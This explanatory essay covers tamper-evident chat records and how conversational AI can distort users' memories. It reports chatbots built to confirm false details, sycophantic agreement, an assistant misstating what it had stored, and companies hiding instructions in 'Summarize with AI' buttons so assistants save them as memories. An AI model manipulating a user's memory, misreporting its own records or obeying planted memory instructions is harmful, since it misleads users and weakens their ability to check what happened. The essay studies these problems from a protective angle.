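# Tamper-evident conversation records and the detection of covert AI influence on memory

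## What would a conversation record be used to check?

A tamper-evident conversation record is a stored copy of what a person and an AI assistant wrote to each other, in a form that lets anyone who checks it detect a later change, though it does not prevent one. Computer-security researchers developed the basic technique for system logs, because an intruder may also edit the log of the break-in. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to conversations with language models, mostly for legal reasons. Courts and investigators have begun to rely on chat histories as evidence, and existing platforms offer no reliable way to verify what a model wrote, in what context and when.

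The same record could also serve a more private purpose, which is to check whether an assistant has changed what a user remembers or how they feel about it. Some people talk to one assistant for months about their friends, family and work. When the assistant refers back to conversations they have half forgotten, they have to decide whether to believe it. They might be able to check if nobody could alter the history unnoticed, they kept their own copy, and an outside auditor examined what the assistant wrote and stored.

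### Transcript, saved memory and recollection

In an invented example, a user named Ruth tells her assistant in March that her friend Dana forgot her birthday and then apologised. When Dana comes up again in September, the assistant says that Dana never apologised, and Ruth now remembers it that way too.

The *transcript* is the full text of what Ruth and the assistant wrote to each other, in order, with timestamps. It contains her message from March and the assistant's claim from September, which contradict each other.

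A *saved memory* is a note about the user that the assistant's system stores and reuses in later conversations. *AI Chatbots Are Building an 'Algorithmic Self-Portrait' of You* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that systems such as ChatGPT keep information from past chats and use it to personalise later replies, through processes that users cannot always see. These notes exist separately from the conversations they came from. According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, which retells an investigation by the news site 404 Media, contractors who review ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI receive a "user memories summary" with each one. When a system inserts such a note into a new conversation, the note becomes a *hidden input*, which is text that the model receives but the user does not see in the chat. Instructions from the company that runs the service are another example.

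Suppose the note about Ruth reads "Friend Dana forgot user's birthday." The note is true but leaves out the apology. A model working in September from the note alone, without the March transcript, could easily assume that Dana never apologised, even though nobody had lied or tampered with anything.

Ruth's *recollection* is what she now remembers, regardless of what any record contains. It is the hardest of the three to inspect because nobody can export it, and her only copy of what she remembered in March is whatever she wrote down.

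A user's memory can be correct even when it disagrees with the transcript. When DW, the German broadcaster, asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in English whether Taiwan is a sovereign state, the chatbot gave a detailed 662-word answer, then replaced it seconds later with "Let's talk about something else". Fortune (2025) described the same behaviour with questions about the Tiananmen massacre and the Uyghurs. A user who remembers reading the long answer is right, even if the chat now shows only the refusal. Designers of a record therefore have to decide whether it should hold what appeared on the screen or only what remained there afterwards.

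The March message is good evidence that Ruth *wrote* that Dana apologised. It is weaker evidence that Dana apologised, because Ruth could have misread a text from Dana or been generous. Similarly, Xing and colleagues' system can show that an exchange took place in a given form, but it does not check whether the answers in it are correct.

### What might have happened to Ruth's memory

If Dana did apologise, Ruth had what psychologists call a *false memory* in September. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) defines this as a recollection of an event that did not occur or that differs significantly from what occurred. Ruth's is of the second kind, because the birthday and the hurt were real but the ending she remembered was wrong.

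She may also have forgotten where the idea came from. *Source memory* is memory of where a statement came from, as opposed to its content. Ruth might doubt that Dana never apologised if she remembered that the assistant told her so, but she has little reason to doubt it if it feels like something she lived through. A transcript could help because it records the author and date of every sentence.

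*Emotional drift* is a gradual change in a person's feelings towards the assistant, other people or themselves over many conversations. Ruth might write about Dana affectionately in March, with some irritation in June and coldly in September. People fall out for ordinary reasons, so the change alone does not show that the assistant caused it.

*Covert influence* is influence on a person's memory or feelings that the person does not notice and was not told about. It need not be intentional. The careless note about the birthday would count if it led Ruth to a false memory, as would a deliberate campaign against Dana. This makes the term broad, but a definition that required intent would force a user to prove somebody's motive before she could ask what had happened to her memory.

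### Hashes and signatures

Tamper-evidence relies on two tools. The simpler one is the *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one letter gives a different one. Cryptographers choose hash functions for which nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text with the same hash. If Ruth writes down the hash of her March conversation, she can ask the provider for that conversation in September, compute the hash again and compare the two. Matching hashes mean that the text is identical. If the hashes differ, she knows that the text has changed, but she needs her own copy to find out how.

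She also has to keep the hash where the person altering the text cannot reach it. Someone who can edit a message on the provider's server can compute a new hash for the edited version and overwrite the old one.

A *digital signature* is a mark that only the holder of a secret key can make and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If the provider signs the hash of the March conversation and gives Ruth the signature, the provider cannot plausibly deny in September that it once held that text. Ruth also cannot invent a damning conversation and attribute it to the provider, because she cannot forge the provider's signature. Xing and colleagues plan for both a server that forges or deletes messages and a user who discloses selected passages or fabricates context to blame the server. Systems for whole accounts combine these tools into hash chains and Merkle roots, which tie many messages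 to a single fingerprint.

Hashes and signatures establish *integrity*, which means that nobody has changed what the record contains. *Completeness*, which means that nobody has left anything out, is a separate property and harder to secure. In April 2026 the companion app CHAI began showing users only their last 14 days of messages. PiunikaWeb (2026), a small technology news site, reported that the company sent no alert or email beforehand. The remaining messages could all have been authentic. With a limit like that, Ruth's account of the apology would have disappeared by April, and in September she would have had nothing to check the assistant's claim against.

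### Four routes to the same mistake

Ruth could arrive at her false memory in four different ways, and a tamper-evident record deals directly with only one of them.

**Someone alters the stored history.** Ruth scrolls back to March, finds the apology missing from a message, and concludes that she misremembered. Someone other than the provider could have removed it. An intruder with a victim's login tokens or access to the chat window may edit or delete messages to cover their tracks, according to *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, an entry in the catalogue of attack methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit.

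Users can change the text as well. Character.AI, a service for conversations with invented characters, lets them rewrite a character's replies. After a mother in Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, the company told CBS News that the boy himself had written some of the most explicit replies in his chats (*Florida mother files lawsuit against AI company over teen son's death*). The service labels such replies "edited", Michigan Public (2024) noted in its coverage of a later suit, but an outsider has to trust the company that the labels are right. A signature on each reply as the model first produced it would let an outsider detect edits without that trust, because engineers designed tamper-evidence so that the check fails when somebody changes the words.

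**The assistant misstates the past during a chat.** Here the March message is intact, and the assistant contradicts it in September. A tamper-evident record will preserve both the true statement and the false one, each with a valid signature. Ruth, an auditor or a program that searches her copy still has to compare them to find the contradiction. The signatures help indirectly by preventing a dispute over which text is genuine.

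An AI system can make misstatements of this kind without bad intent. Brinsa's *ChatGPT Lost the Data and Kept the User* repeats a local newspaper's account of a man who had spent three hours organising legal documents with ChatGPT. The chatbot insisted that it still had his data, but when he asked where, it said it did not know what he was talking about. The story is second-hand and concerns lost work rather than a lasting false memory, but a user who relied on either answer would have been wrong about what had happened earlier in the chat.

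**The assistant steers what the user remembers through wording or repetition.** It might ask Ruth how it felt when Dana "just let it pass", or bring up the forgotten birthday every few weeks but never mention the apology. No single message has to contain a false statement that could be checked. In the experiment by Chan and colleagues, a chatbot asked leading questions and then praised wrong answers, which produced false memories on 36.4% of the items tested.

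Repetition can also affect belief. A screenwriter named Small told Michigan Public (2026) that in 2025 ChatGPT began to insist she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lifetimes. She thought it crazy at first. "And after a while it gets to feel real," she said. Her account is one person's recollection, and it concerns a belief rather than the memory of an event. An integrity check would have offered her little, because nobody had altered the chats and the influence was in the messages themselves. A reader looking for steering in Ruth's transcript would have to search months of messages for a pattern and compare what the assistant emphasised with what Ruth had originally told it.

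**The person misremembers unaided.** Chan and colleagues also had a control group, who watched the same silent video of a robbery as the other participants but did not talk to a chatbot or answer misleading questions before the memory test. They had false memories on 10.8% of the test items immediately afterwards and on 20.4% a week later. Taking the first test may have contributed to the rise, so it may not have been entirely unaided. Still, the rate nearly doubled in a week without any interviewer, and six months have passed for Ruth. If she has simply forgotten the apology, she can find out only by rereading the March message.

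| How Ruth comes to be wrong | The stored March message | What would bring it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the apology from the history | Changed | The hash or signature check fails |
| The assistant says that Dana never apologised | Intact | Someone compares the September message with the March one |
| The assistant dwells on the birthday and leaves out the apology | Intact | Someone reads months of messages for a pattern and compares them with the March account |
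| Ruth forgets the apology by herself | Intact | Ruth rereads the March message |

The routes can also combine. Ruth may have begun to forget the apology by June and so accepted the assistant's claim in September without question. A successful integrity check would then rule out an altered conversation history, but it would not show how much of the mistake was hers or whether someone else had told her the same thing.

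### Has a provider ever rewritten a user's history?

A brief search of news coverage and research papers found no documented case of an AI provider deliberately rewriting a user's conversation history to influence that user. Such a case may have gone unnoticed, since the user would often have nothing to compare the altered text with. On present evidence, protection against rewriting by providers is a precaution. It is a reasonable one because providers store the only full copy and decide how to display it, and companies outside AI have used that kind of control.

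In April 2018 Facebook admitted that it had removed old messages sent by Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, from recipients' inboxes, leaving them with only their own half of the conversation. Ordinary users could not do this. Segarra (2018) reports in *Facebook Deleted the Sent Messages of Its Top Executives* that the company told reporters it had changed how long it kept executives' messages after hackers took Sony Pictures' emails in 2014. The stated motive was security, and nothing suggests that Facebook wanted to change what anyone remembered.

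Vice's *Facebook Promises Not to Secretly Delete More of Zuckerberg’s Messages For Now* reports that the deleted messages were also missing from the files produced by Facebook's own download tool. Tara Francis Chan's *Facebook secretly deleted some of Mark Zuckerberg’s private messages* explains that email receipts Facebook had sent at the time proved the messages had existed. An export that a user requests later comes from the same database as the messages shown on screen, so it will have the same gaps. The receipts had left Facebook's control years earlier, and Ruth would need a record that is also outside the provider's control.

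Reddit is a case of rewriting rather than removal. In November 2016 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, admitted that he had edited users' comments for about an hour. The users had been insulting him by his username, and he replaced it with the names of moderators of a pro-Trump forum so that the insults appeared to target them. Yeung (2016), in *Reddit CEO Apologizes for Editing Critical Comments Amid Pizzagate*, quotes users who objected that nobody could now trust that any comment on the site was written by its supposed author. Huffman made his edits briefly, out of irritation, and in public, where the writers could see them, whereas a private conversation from six months ago is likely to have only the user as a reader, and the user may not reread it.

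The nearest case in AI involves outside companies trying to change an assistant's saved memories. Security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found businesses hiding instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button sends the user's assistant an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The companies wanted to sell products by changing the assistant's later answers, which did not require altering past conversations. Checking old transcripts for changes would therefore find nothing wrong. A tamper-evident log of saved memories would be more useful because it would show the day each memory appeared, but the user would still have to read the log and realise that she had never asked for the memory to be saved.

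## Can talking to a chatbot change what people remember?

Ruth's case assumes that a remark from an assistant can change what a person remembers. Psychologists have measured this effect with remarks from other people since the 1970s. The experiments with chatbots are recent and few, and most of their methods come from that older work.

### Misleading questions before chatbots

In 1974 the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked how fast the cars had been going. Chan and colleagues recount that the estimates differed markedly depending on whether the question said the cars "hit", "bumped", "collided with" or "contacted" each other. But a speed estimate is partly a guess, so the verb could have changed the guess without changing the memory of the film.

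Later experiments tested memory more directly. Participants saw a crime or an accident, then read or heard an account of it with a few wrong details, such as a yield sign instead of a stop sign. Finally, they answered questions about what they had originally seen. According to *False memories and biased judgments for physical touch*, which summarises this procedure, a notable proportion of people report the wrong detail as part of the original scene. Psychologists call this the *misinformation effect*.

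*The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, reports a robust effect but attributes part of it to "demand effects", in which participants give the answer they think the experimenter wants. Most of the rest could be explained either by people keeping only one version of a detail or by the newer version blocking the older one. If the older memory is only blocked, a reminder might bring it back.

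### How people lose track of a source

The main theory of why source memory fails is the *source-monitoring framework*. In this framework, as described in *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026), people infer where a memory came from using what they saw or heard, when and where it happened, how they felt, and whether they recall the effort of thinking it up. When these clues do not distinguish one source from another, people rely on how familiar the idea feels or how easily it comes to mind.

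When two sources sound alike, people have few clues to which one a memory came from. Zindulka and colleagues cite an older experiment by Landau and Marsh in which participants alternated between solving word puzzles themselves and copying sentences from the experimenter. They later misattributed a large share of the material, none of which came from a computer.

A long chat has the same problem. If Dana's sister had told Ruth about the missing apology, Ruth might remember a voice, a kitchen and an awkward pause. But the assistant's sentences appear on the same screen as Ruth's own, often in words she used first. They are also easy to read, and people can mistake that ease for a sign that they had the thought themselves.

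Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated suggestions made people more likely to remember witnessing something they had not seen. Varying the context of the repetitions made it harder for people to identify where the suggestion came from. An assistant would vary the context in the same way if it mentioned the forgotten birthday while helping with a gift list, then a holiday and then a difficult email, even if nobody had planned it.

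### Chatbots with instructions to mislead

In 2024, Chan and colleagues adapted the misinformation procedure to test chatbots. Their 200 participants watched the two-and-a-half-minute robbery video and then played Pac-Man for about as long. The researchers had randomly assigned them to four groups of 50. Three groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, one in an online survey, one with a scripted chatbot and one with a generative chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The fourth group skipped this step.

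Five of the questions contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The survey and the scripted chatbot moved on to the next question. The researchers had instructed the generative chatbot to confirm answers that fitted the false detail, and usually to elaborate. When one participant said yes to the camera, the chatbot replied that it had probably captured the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot answered that this did not match "the records we have". That participant later reported seeing one.

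Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table shows the share of the five false details that participants in each group reported seeing.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, the generative chatbot produced more than three times as many false memories as no questioning and 1.7 times as many as the survey. The percentages are averages across details, so 36.4% means that people had an average of 1.82 false details out of five. The paper's wording sometimes wrongly suggests that 36.4% of people had a false memory.

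The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey on the first day, which suggests that asking the questions in a chat window had little effect by itself. The generative chatbot probably differed because it also gave feedback. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," Loftus, who worked on the experiment, said in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. But no group received the same feedback from a human interviewer or in print, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot influences memory more than a person would.

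After a week, the generative chatbot group still had significantly more false memories than the group without questioning, but no longer significantly more than the survey group (P = 0.148) or the scripted group (P = 0.100). The gap with the survey group shrank because that group had more false memories than before. With fewer than 50 people per group, the experiment could easily miss a moderate difference, so these results do not show that the differences had disappeared. However, the "1.7 times" figure was measured on the same afternoon and should not be quoted as a lasting effect.

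Confidence in false memories showed a similar pattern. Chan and colleagues scored it from 0 to 3, according to how firmly a person affirmed the false detail. It averaged 1.02 among people questioned by the generative chatbot and 0.48 among those who were not questioned. A week later, the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. Confidence in true memories hardly differed between the groups, so people who had absorbed false details did not generally feel less sure of what they had seen.

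Some of these answers may reflect deference rather than memory. The participants believed they were talking to an "AI police chatbot" with access to evidence, and someone who has just heard from the police that there was a tattoo may tick "yes" while privately unsure. The second test weakens this explanation a little, because people took it a week later in a separate survey with no chatbot present. But they could have remembered what the chatbot had told them and still trusted it.

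Several of the same researchers tried a subtler method the next year. In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people an article to read. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, Hedrih's (2026) report for the psychology news site PsyPost, describes the details. Each person read about an election in Thailand, the development of a drug or shoplifting in Britain. Participants had a short distraction, and the researchers then assigned 36 of them to each of five conditions: an honest AI summary of the article, a misleading summary, a discussion with an honest chatbot, a discussion with a misleading one, or nothing further. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones. Participants then judged whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article, as ten of them had.

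People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. The result for the misleading summary is less clear. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that the summary increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. Both the chatbot and the summary contained misinformation, but only the chatbot involved a conversation, so comparing them suggests that discussing a false claim distorts memory more than reading it does. The reason could be the extra time, the repetition or the effort of replying, and this comparison can't separate them.

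Unlike in the robbery experiment, the misleading chatbot left people less confident in the true points they remembered than people in the honest conditions were. Ruth could be harmed this way without forming a false memory. She might still recall the apology but trust that memory less after the assistant contradicted it.

In both experiments, participants had come across the false details in a question or a chat, not in the video or article, so their error was at least partly one of source memory.

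### Confusion without deception

Both of those experiments relied on a chatbot instructed to mislead. Zindulka and colleagues used a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini with a single instruction: "You are a helpful assistant." Their 184 participants gathered five ideas for solving each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the ocean. They came up with half of the ideas alone and took the other half from the chatbot. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, half of the time alone and half with the chatbot, so that each participant covered every combination of human and AI work.

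About a week later, the participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and then did the same for the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first, so probably few had kept notes.

| Idea from | Sentence from | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
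|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

Zindulka and colleagues report that the odds of a correct answer about the idea were 95% lower in the second row than in the first. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one, and here they fell from about 12 to about 0.6. The share of correct answers fell by much less, from 92.4% to 37.7%. In the reverse case, where the person had the idea and the AI wrote it up, the odds were 86% lower.

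Participants who had written up the AI's ideas did worse than the 50% expected by chance, because they mostly claimed those ideas as their own. According to a statistical model that separates remembering from guessing, people remembered the source of an idea in only an estimated 39% of the cases where they recognised the sentence. In the rest they guessed, and they tended to credit themselves.

Participants also did not notice how badly they were doing. Their average confidence about an idea's source, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 85 when they had worked alone and 80 when they had written up an AI idea, although their accuracy was less than half as high with the AI idea. With AI ideas, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. At the end, participants overestimated their overall accuracy by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

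The test may have made the second row look worse. Participants saw the sentence again but never the idea on its own. Anyone who guessed the idea's source from the sentence's style would tend to be right when one source had supplied both and wrong when the sources differed, which is roughly the pattern in the table. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people were right about the wording in about 80 to 90% of cases, far above the 50 to 55% people usually manage when trying to spot AI text by its style. This is good evidence that people remembered the sentences, but weaker evidence that they remembered where the ideas came from, because a person could remember writing a sentence and wrongly infer that the idea was theirs too.

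The experiment also had no group that worked with a human partner, so it cannot show that AI is worse than a human colleague. For someone who talks mostly to an assistant, the comparison may not matter much. Suppose the assistant suggests in June that Dana takes Ruth for granted, and Ruth replies with two paragraphs of examples. By September, Ruth may remember reaching that conclusion herself. Of the three experiments, this one comes closest to the *covert influence* that a conversation record would have to reveal, because nobody lied and the participants did not notice.

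### From a robbery video to a person's own life

All three experiments used material that meant little to the participants. The two that planted false details did so within minutes, in one session, and participants could see the original only once. Hedrih points out that people outside the laboratory usually have several sources of information and can check the points that concern them, as Ruth could by asking Dana.

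It is unclear whether memories of one's own life are better protected. People have often gone over them many times and have feelings attached to them, but psychologists have implanted false childhood memories in some adults. In the "lost in the mall" experiment, published by Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell in 1995, 25% of participants came to report a fictitious childhood episode of getting lost in a shopping centre. In a larger replication in 2023, the figure was 35%. Chan and colleagues also cite a combined analysis of eight such studies with 423 participants, in which 30.4% formed a false memory. The rate was 46.1% when the suggestion included facts about the person and an exercise in imagining the event, but no photograph of it. An assistant that keeps saved memories already has facts about the person that could be used in this way.

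*People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025), by researchers who reanalysed data from a replication of the mall experiment, disputes how easily people form false memories of whole events. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails*, reports that plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only when people heard that the event had happened once. Ruth's error is plausible, concerns a single occasion and changes only the ending of a real event. It should be easier to produce than an invented childhood episode, though nobody has tested that with a chatbot.

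Months of conversation also differ from a single event in that the chats resemble one another. Smołka and Rubínová (2026), in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event*, note that few studies have examined how suggestible adults are about repeated events. Their 309 participants watched four similar videos of surveillance missions before they received the misinformation, and a warning afterwards made them less likely to accept it. The videos are still very different from half a year of messages about friends and family.

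Experience with chatbots might protect people, but the evidence is mixed. Chan and colleagues found that participants less familiar with chatbots formed more false memories, but so did those more familiar with AI in general. Knowing that material comes from an AI does not seem to be enough to protect people. In a related experiment with 200 people, summarised by MIT Media Lab, AI-generated videos made from AI-edited photographs produced 2.05 times as many false recollections as the unedited photographs. Flam reports in *AI doesn’t just lie, it can make you believe it* that the participants knew from the start that they would see AI-made content.

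An ordinary assistant has no instruction to plant false details, but it may agree too readily with users, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. Chan and colleagues built a crude version of this into their chatbot. If Ruth had already begun to forget the apology and wrote in June that Dana "never even said sorry", an agreeable assistant could strengthen her error without having caused it. This is my extrapolation from the laboratory result, and no experiment has tested it.

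Talking to a chatbot can also help memory. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), mock witnesses who gave a chatbot a short account soon after the event remembered more in a later interview with a person. The chatbot asked brief questions and didn't plant false details. Together with the robbery experiment, this suggests that the danger depends on what a chatbot asks and how it responds to the answers.

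The two experiments with a misleading chatbot came from overlapping teams, and a search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no independent replication of either. The search also found no experiment that tracked people's memories of their own lives over months of chatting. The closest study, *Remember You* (2026), looks at how people use "deadbots", chatbots that imitate someone who has died, to reconstruct memories of that person, but it does not test the accuracy of those memories. Research on real chat logs covers longer periods, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), for example, draws on 19 users with severe delusional episodes and includes no experimental manipulation.

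In a more informative experiment, people would write down what they remember of recent events in their own lives before they begin using an assistant. Over several months, some would discuss those events with it while others discussed unrelated things, and everyone would then describe the same events again. The researchers would need the first accounts and the complete transcripts to tell which changes had come up in conversation, but they would not need to plant any false details.

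## What can users see today of what was said and what was stored?

To settle the question of Dana's apology, Ruth would have to start with what her provider lets her see and download. ChatGPT is the best-documented case, because OpenAI publishes detailed help pages about its records and researchers have examined the files users receive.

### Getting a copy of the transcript

Ruth can scroll back to March in the app or ask for a copy of her whole history. OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data* describes two ways to request the copy, through the ChatGPT settings or through a separate Privacy Portal. The copy can take up to seven days to arrive, and a download link requested through the settings expires after 24 hours. The download is a ZIP archive containing the conversations in JSON, a plain-text format that programs can read, and a viewer that lets her search them in a browser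 without uploading them.

People with Business, Enterprise or Healthcare accounts cannot export their chats themselves and have to ask the workspace owner. OpenAI advises anyone moving a personal account into such a workspace to export their chats first, since they may not be able to afterwards.

An export cannot restore deleted chats. Ruth can give ChatGPT an old export to consult in a new conversation, but OpenAI notes that this does not return the old chats to her history.

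If Ruth had exported her chats in April, she would have had the apology in a file that OpenAI could no longer change. She might still struggle to convince anyone else that the file was genuine, because OpenAI's export instructions mention no digital signature or hash, and she could alter a JSON file in any text editor.

An exported ChatGPT file may contain more of a conversation than the screen shows. Portable AI Memory's *OpenAI / ChatGPT*, documentation from a community project, reports that exports in February 2026 stored each conversation as a branching structure instead of a simple list. When a user edits a message or asks for a new answer, this structure can keep the old version on a separate branch, so she could look there for an answer she replaced. However, OpenAI does not promise to keep these branches and can change the format without notice.

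According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the details exported with each message include its creation time and the model used. Ruth could therefore check whether different models answered her in March and September. She could not tell from a model's name which hidden inputs it received.

Temporary chats are poorly suited to anything Ruth may want to check later. They do not create or update memories, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, and they become regular chats only if she saves them. A temporary chat can still draw on existing memories unless she opts out before starting it.

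Companion apps can be more restrictive. CHAI shows only the last 14 days of messages, so users have to copy them within that time to be sure of keeping them. On Character.AI, a transcript may include replies that the user rewrote.

### Seeing what the assistant remembers

Saved memories used to be easier to inspect. When OpenAI introduced them in April 2024, they were a list of separate notes that users could read and delete. A year later, the company added a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that draws on past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, announced a new version of memory built around that process. The new version combines information from many conversations and revises it over time. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

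Users of the new version see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI says the summary is incomplete and may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* argues that this makes the memory harder to audit than the old list. Ruth can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about Dana, but the model would generate that answer like any other, and it could be wrong.

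Some replies come with a "Sources" button, which shows past chats, saved memories or files that ChatGPT used to personalise the answer. This is the closest Ruth can get to seeing the hidden inputs. If Sources listed the note "Friend Dana forgot user's birthday" for the September reply, she could see where the assistant's mistake might have come from. But OpenAI warns that Sources may not show every factor behind a reply. The button also disappears when a user shares a conversation through a link, so a friend helping Ruth investigate would see the false claim without the note.

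OpenAI lets some users switch back to the older list of saved memories. Some plans also include a version history for these memories, which could help Ruth find out when one appeared or changed.

Deleting things is complicated because ChatGPT stores notes separately from chats:

| What Ruth does | What remains |
|---|---|
| Deletes the March chat | Any saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Deletes the saved memory | The March chat, and possibly a log of the deleted note for up to 30 days |
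| Selects "Don't mention this again" | The chat, file or email that the information came from |
| Stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats | The chats themselves and any saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | Past chats |

The first row is a problem for Ruth if she regrets having written about Dana and deletes the March conversation. She would destroy her only evidence of the apology and could leave the misleading note in place. OpenAI tells users who want to remove information altogether to delete the note, the chat in which they first shared the information, and any other source that contains it.

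### What European law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people two rights beyond downloading their data. Under Article 15, the right of access, Ruth could ask OpenAI whether it processes personal data about her and obtain a copy. The company would also have to tell her why it uses the data, who has received it and how long it expects to keep it. It normally has one month to answer and can take two more for a complicated request.

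Article 20, the right to data portability, entitles people to a copy of their data in a structured, commonly used and machine-readable format, such as JSON, so that they can take it to another service. But it covers only data that the person provided, and only when a company processes that data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. European regulators count records of how someone used a service as "provided", but not the conclusions a company drew from them.

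Ruth's message about the apology therefore falls under Article 20. A note in which ChatGPT inferred that she resents Dana probably does not, though Article 15 should cover the note because it is information about her. Instructions that the model receives for every user are not about Ruth, so neither article clearly covers them. A company may also withhold part of a copy to protect other people's rights.

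Neither article requires the company to sign the copy or gives Ruth a way to confirm that it is complete. If she suspected a gap, she would have to complain to a regulator or go to court.

### What researchers found in the saved memories

Dash and colleagues studied the notes ChatGPT keeps about its users. They recruited regular users through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. These users obtained their ChatGPT files under Article 15, the right of access, and donated them. The team analysed the files of 80 people, of whom 65 had saved memories, and found 2,050 entries.

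The files made it possible to trace each note to the message that prompted it. When ChatGPT saved a note, it called an internal tool named "bio", which returned the phrase "model set context updated". Each message in the file also had a "parent" label that identified the message before it. The researchers searched for the phrase, then followed the labels back to the message in which ChatGPT had written the note, and from there to the user's message. Someone with an export from that period could trace their own notes the same way.

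The researchers detected a user request for only 84 of the notes, or 4%. ChatGPT appears to have created the other 96% without being asked. The researchers looked for words such as "remember", "store" and "note that", so they would have missed requests phrased differently. The examples they give are all in English, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined a larger collection of 7,051 memory updates from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It used a less strict search for requests, which covered English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for misspellings. ChatGPT had made 95.36% of these updates automatically. Because the two figures are so close, the crude word search probably did not distort the first one much.

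ChatGPT can display a notice when it automatically saves a note, but the notice did not appear every time when Zaman and Hoque tried this. So Ruth may never have learned that the assistant had saved anything about the birthday.

#### Notes about feelings

Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of the notes held psychological information, such as what a person felt, wanted, intended or believed. One described a user who "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family". OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the notes, and when two of the researchers checked a sample by hand, they agreed with it 93% of the time on average.

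Most of this information concerned lasting goals. Of the psychological notes, 73% contained a desire and only 14% an emotion, so about 7% of all the notes recorded how someone felt. If Ruth's affection for Dana cooled between March and September, her transcripts would be much more likely to show the change than her saved memories.

Zaman and Hoque argue that ChatGPT also turns passing complaints into permanent traits, for example by recording a question about a cough as an ongoing condition. They support this with selected examples, rewritten to protect the users, but do not count how often it happens. Their health figures also warrant caution, because the classifier found health information in 41% of the notes but gave 82% of them the score meant for notes with no personal health data.

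#### How accurate the notes were

Dash and colleagues conclude that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. They calculated the share of each memory's words that also appeared in the user's messages or in earlier memories, and the average was 84%. The remaining 16% is the average share of words without a match, not the share of memories that were false. Many of these words will be harmless, because ChatGPT often paraphrased.

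A note with a high match can still be false. "Ruth forgot Dana's birthday" has the same words as "Dana forgot Ruth's birthday." If earlier notes also count as support, one mistaken note could make the next one look well founded. When the researchers compared the notes only with the messages that had prompted them, the average match fell to 47%.

In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read each note alongside the user's history and judged whether the note followed from the history. It rated 77% of the notes as directly stated or fairly summarised, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. The last two groups make up about 185 of the 2,050 notes.

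Even the notes that the judging model called unsupported were not all errors. Some users had uploaded files that the model did not see. In one case, a user attached a file to a request for a cover letter, and ChatGPT saved the user's name. The model called that note unsupported, presumably because the name was in the file. In other cases, ChatGPT inferred slightly more than the evidence supported. When a user asked for "bands like Nirvana", it saved a note that the user liked Nirvana, which is a reasonable guess.

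Neither test would have caught the problem with Ruth's note. "Friend Dana forgot user's birthday" uses her own words and follows directly from her message, so it would probably have earned the top rating. To find out how often notes mislead by omission, researchers would have to check what each one left out, preferably by asking the person who wrote the message.

Both studies describe the older system. Zaman and Hoque believe that ChatGPT's current export no longer contains the memory entries. If they are right, a user who exports today cannot repeat the tracing that Dash and colleagues did. Even with the entries, tracing might not work under the new design, because a memory assembled from dozens of chats has no single message that triggered it. Zaman and Hoque also found no memory field when they exported their own data from Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, but this small check does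 not show what those services store.

### Notes that a system keeps rewriting

OpenAI reports that the new design is better at recalling relevant facts about users, following their preferences and keeping up with the passage of time. Those are sensible goals, but an update may remove the earlier wording that someone needs to check a recollection.

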